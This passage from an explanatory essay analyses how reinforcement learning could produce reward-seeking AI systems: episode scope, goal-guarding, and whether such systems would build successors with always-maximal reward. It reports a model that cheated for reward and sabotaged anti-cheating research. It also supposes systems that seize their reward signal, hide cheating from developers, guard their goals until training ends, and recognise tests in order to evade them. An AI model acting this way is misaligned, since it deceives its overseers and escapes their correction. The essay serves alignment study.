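Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.95 times as likely. The share rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 24%, and the covariance is 0.04. This can happen even if the reward function doesn't mention graders, as long as the answers with this reasoning tended to score better.

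Soubki and colleagues call this *hitchhiking*. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they gave some answers a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good answers and less common when it tended to occur in bad ones. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely matched how the influence of wrong hints changed during training.

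Any of our three kinds of mind could arise in this way. When training reinforces good answers, it can also reinforce an accompanying wish for reward, wish for sorted samples, or habit of handling the samples gently. Which of these spreads furthest depends on the training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Experiments with several training set-ups and models supported the framework.

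*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model by Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In each environment, the AI can either work out what will earn reward or rely on habits that suit that task. It gets better at whichever it uses more. Habits for sorting samples may be little help with chess, but skill at working out what earns reward could be useful for both. With enough different environments, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it was rare at first, though the rarer it was, the more variety this takes.

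This result holds if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the habits do. One reader doubted the advantage, because an AI that has to learn to sort before it can benefit from knowing what the grader rewards might do better to put all its effort into sorting. Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over to many tasks without involving reward-seeking.

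The meaning of "reward" in this research is also in some doubt. One reader imagined an AI that gets reward according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. A signal-seeking AI might seize control of its own reward signal and set it as high as possible, while a content-seeking one might force the user to exercise forever. Meinke replied that he wasn't making any claim about how an AI would think of reward. It might think of reward as what the grader wants, what will change its network, or the number stored in a certain place in memory.

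So the "reward-seekers" in these studies need not be strictly signal-seeking minds like Ring and Orseau's agent. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that an AI might want each of its actions to be reinforced, or want people to keep using it, whatever reward it receives.

### One episode or many copies?

Suppose training does produce a system that wants reward for itself. Language models learn in *episodes*, which are single attempts at a task, and many copies of a model work through different episodes at once. An *on-episode* reward-seeker wants reward only in its present episode. A *beyond-episode* reward-seeker wants it for a larger self, such as every copy with the same *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts). The two differ in what "my" refers to in their indexical goal.

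A 2026 analysis of which kind of mind is more likely starts from the text that models learn from before reinforcement learning, which usually describes an AI as one thing with one name, however many copies are running. Developers often then train a consistent character into all the copies. Both could lead a model to think of itself as more than a single conversation.

Reinforcement learning may then discourage beyond-episode reward-seeking whenever one episode can affect another. For example, developers can reward a model for honestly explaining, in a separate episode, how it behaved in an earlier one. A beyond-episode reward-seeker that had cheated might hide this so that developers wouldn't close the loophole, and it would lose reward for the false explanation. Or several copies may share a programming project, with each rewarded only for its own part, so a copy that stops to help the others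 scores lower. Training would gradually weaken the motive to seek reward beyond the episode or teach the model not to act on it.

The last possibility is a form of goal-guarding, in which a beyond-episode reward-seeker could behave like an on-episode one until training ended. However, the two motives are so similar that training might easily turn one into the other before the model learned to guard its goal. According to the analysis, current training also has few episodes that affect each other, so a beyond-episode reward-seeker might survive without hiding.

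For AI systems in the near future, it gives these credences:

| Kind of reward-seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| Wants reward only in the current episode | 55% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and guards that goal | 25% |
| Wants reward beyond the episode and doesn't guard it | 20% |

These probabilities are one tentative judgement, and they add up to 100% only because they exclude systems that aren't reward-seekers. If training had a 30% chance of producing a reward-seeker, the chance of it producing a beyond-episode reward-seeker would be 30% × 45%, or 13.5%.

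Those numbers may still be too favourable to the narrow self. In a comment, Meinke questions two arguments for expecting a narrow, indexical goal. One relies on *persona selection*. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this as the idea that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them. Meinke thinks this could just as well favour goals about something in the real world as goals about the present episode.

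As mild evidence, he cites a model that had learned to cheat for reward and then sabotaged research into preventing such cheating. He thinks the model wanted to make reward easy to get for future copies of itself. Its work could not have affected its reward in that episode. But researchers had set out to create a model that cheated, so this case may be weak evidence about ordinary training.

The other argument is that training several agents together forces each to look after its own reward. Meinke finds that plausible, but points out that developers also train single agents on jobs too long for one session. Such an agent may hand parts of the job to copies of itself, or carry on from a summary of its earlier work. It then does better if it treats the other copies as itself. Meinke expects that models currently get much more of this training than of the competitive kind. That seems to me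 the stronger of his two points.

A mind can care about later copies without caring about their reward, though. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might train future models. For instance, it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. This is closer to a reward-shaped mind protecting its values than to a mind seeking reward for its copies.

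### What each kind would want for a successor

None of these experiments involved a separate successor with its own reward, so the answers in this table are inferences from each kind of system's goals.

| What the system wants | Does a wireheaded successor's reward count? |
|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode | No |
| Reward for every copy with its weights | Yes, while the successor has the same weights |
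| Reward for every model with its name | Yes, if the successor has the name |
| The grader's approval | No, unless a grader is really judging the successor |
| Sorted samples, or other values that reward shaped | No |

An on-episode reward-seeker may not want a helper. The sample sorter took ten days to build one, so it could not have finished within a week-long episode.

A system that wants reward for every copy with its weights has the strongest motive to build an unlocked successor. A language model's grader is normally a separate program, so the system could run a copy of itself with a grader that always gives a reward of 1, much like the sorter with its exact duplicate. If the copy kept learning, its weights could change, and its reward would no longer count toward what the system wants. But under a training method like the one Zhong used, identical rewards produce no learning signal,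 so constant reward alone would not change the weights.

The same system could also want to build ordinary copies with accurate graders, as long as each copy added more reward to the total than it took away. But a copy that answers users after training usually has no grader, so it would add nothing to the total unless somebody connected it to a source of reward.

A goal-guarding system might wait until its training ended to build a successor, because trying sooner could lead its developers to change its goal. A test that let models build a generously rewarded copy could therefore miss the systems most inclined to do so, if they recognised the test. Højmark and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they simply told models what the grader and the users wanted. Some models, including GPT-5.5, treated the conflict between the two as a test and sided with the users.
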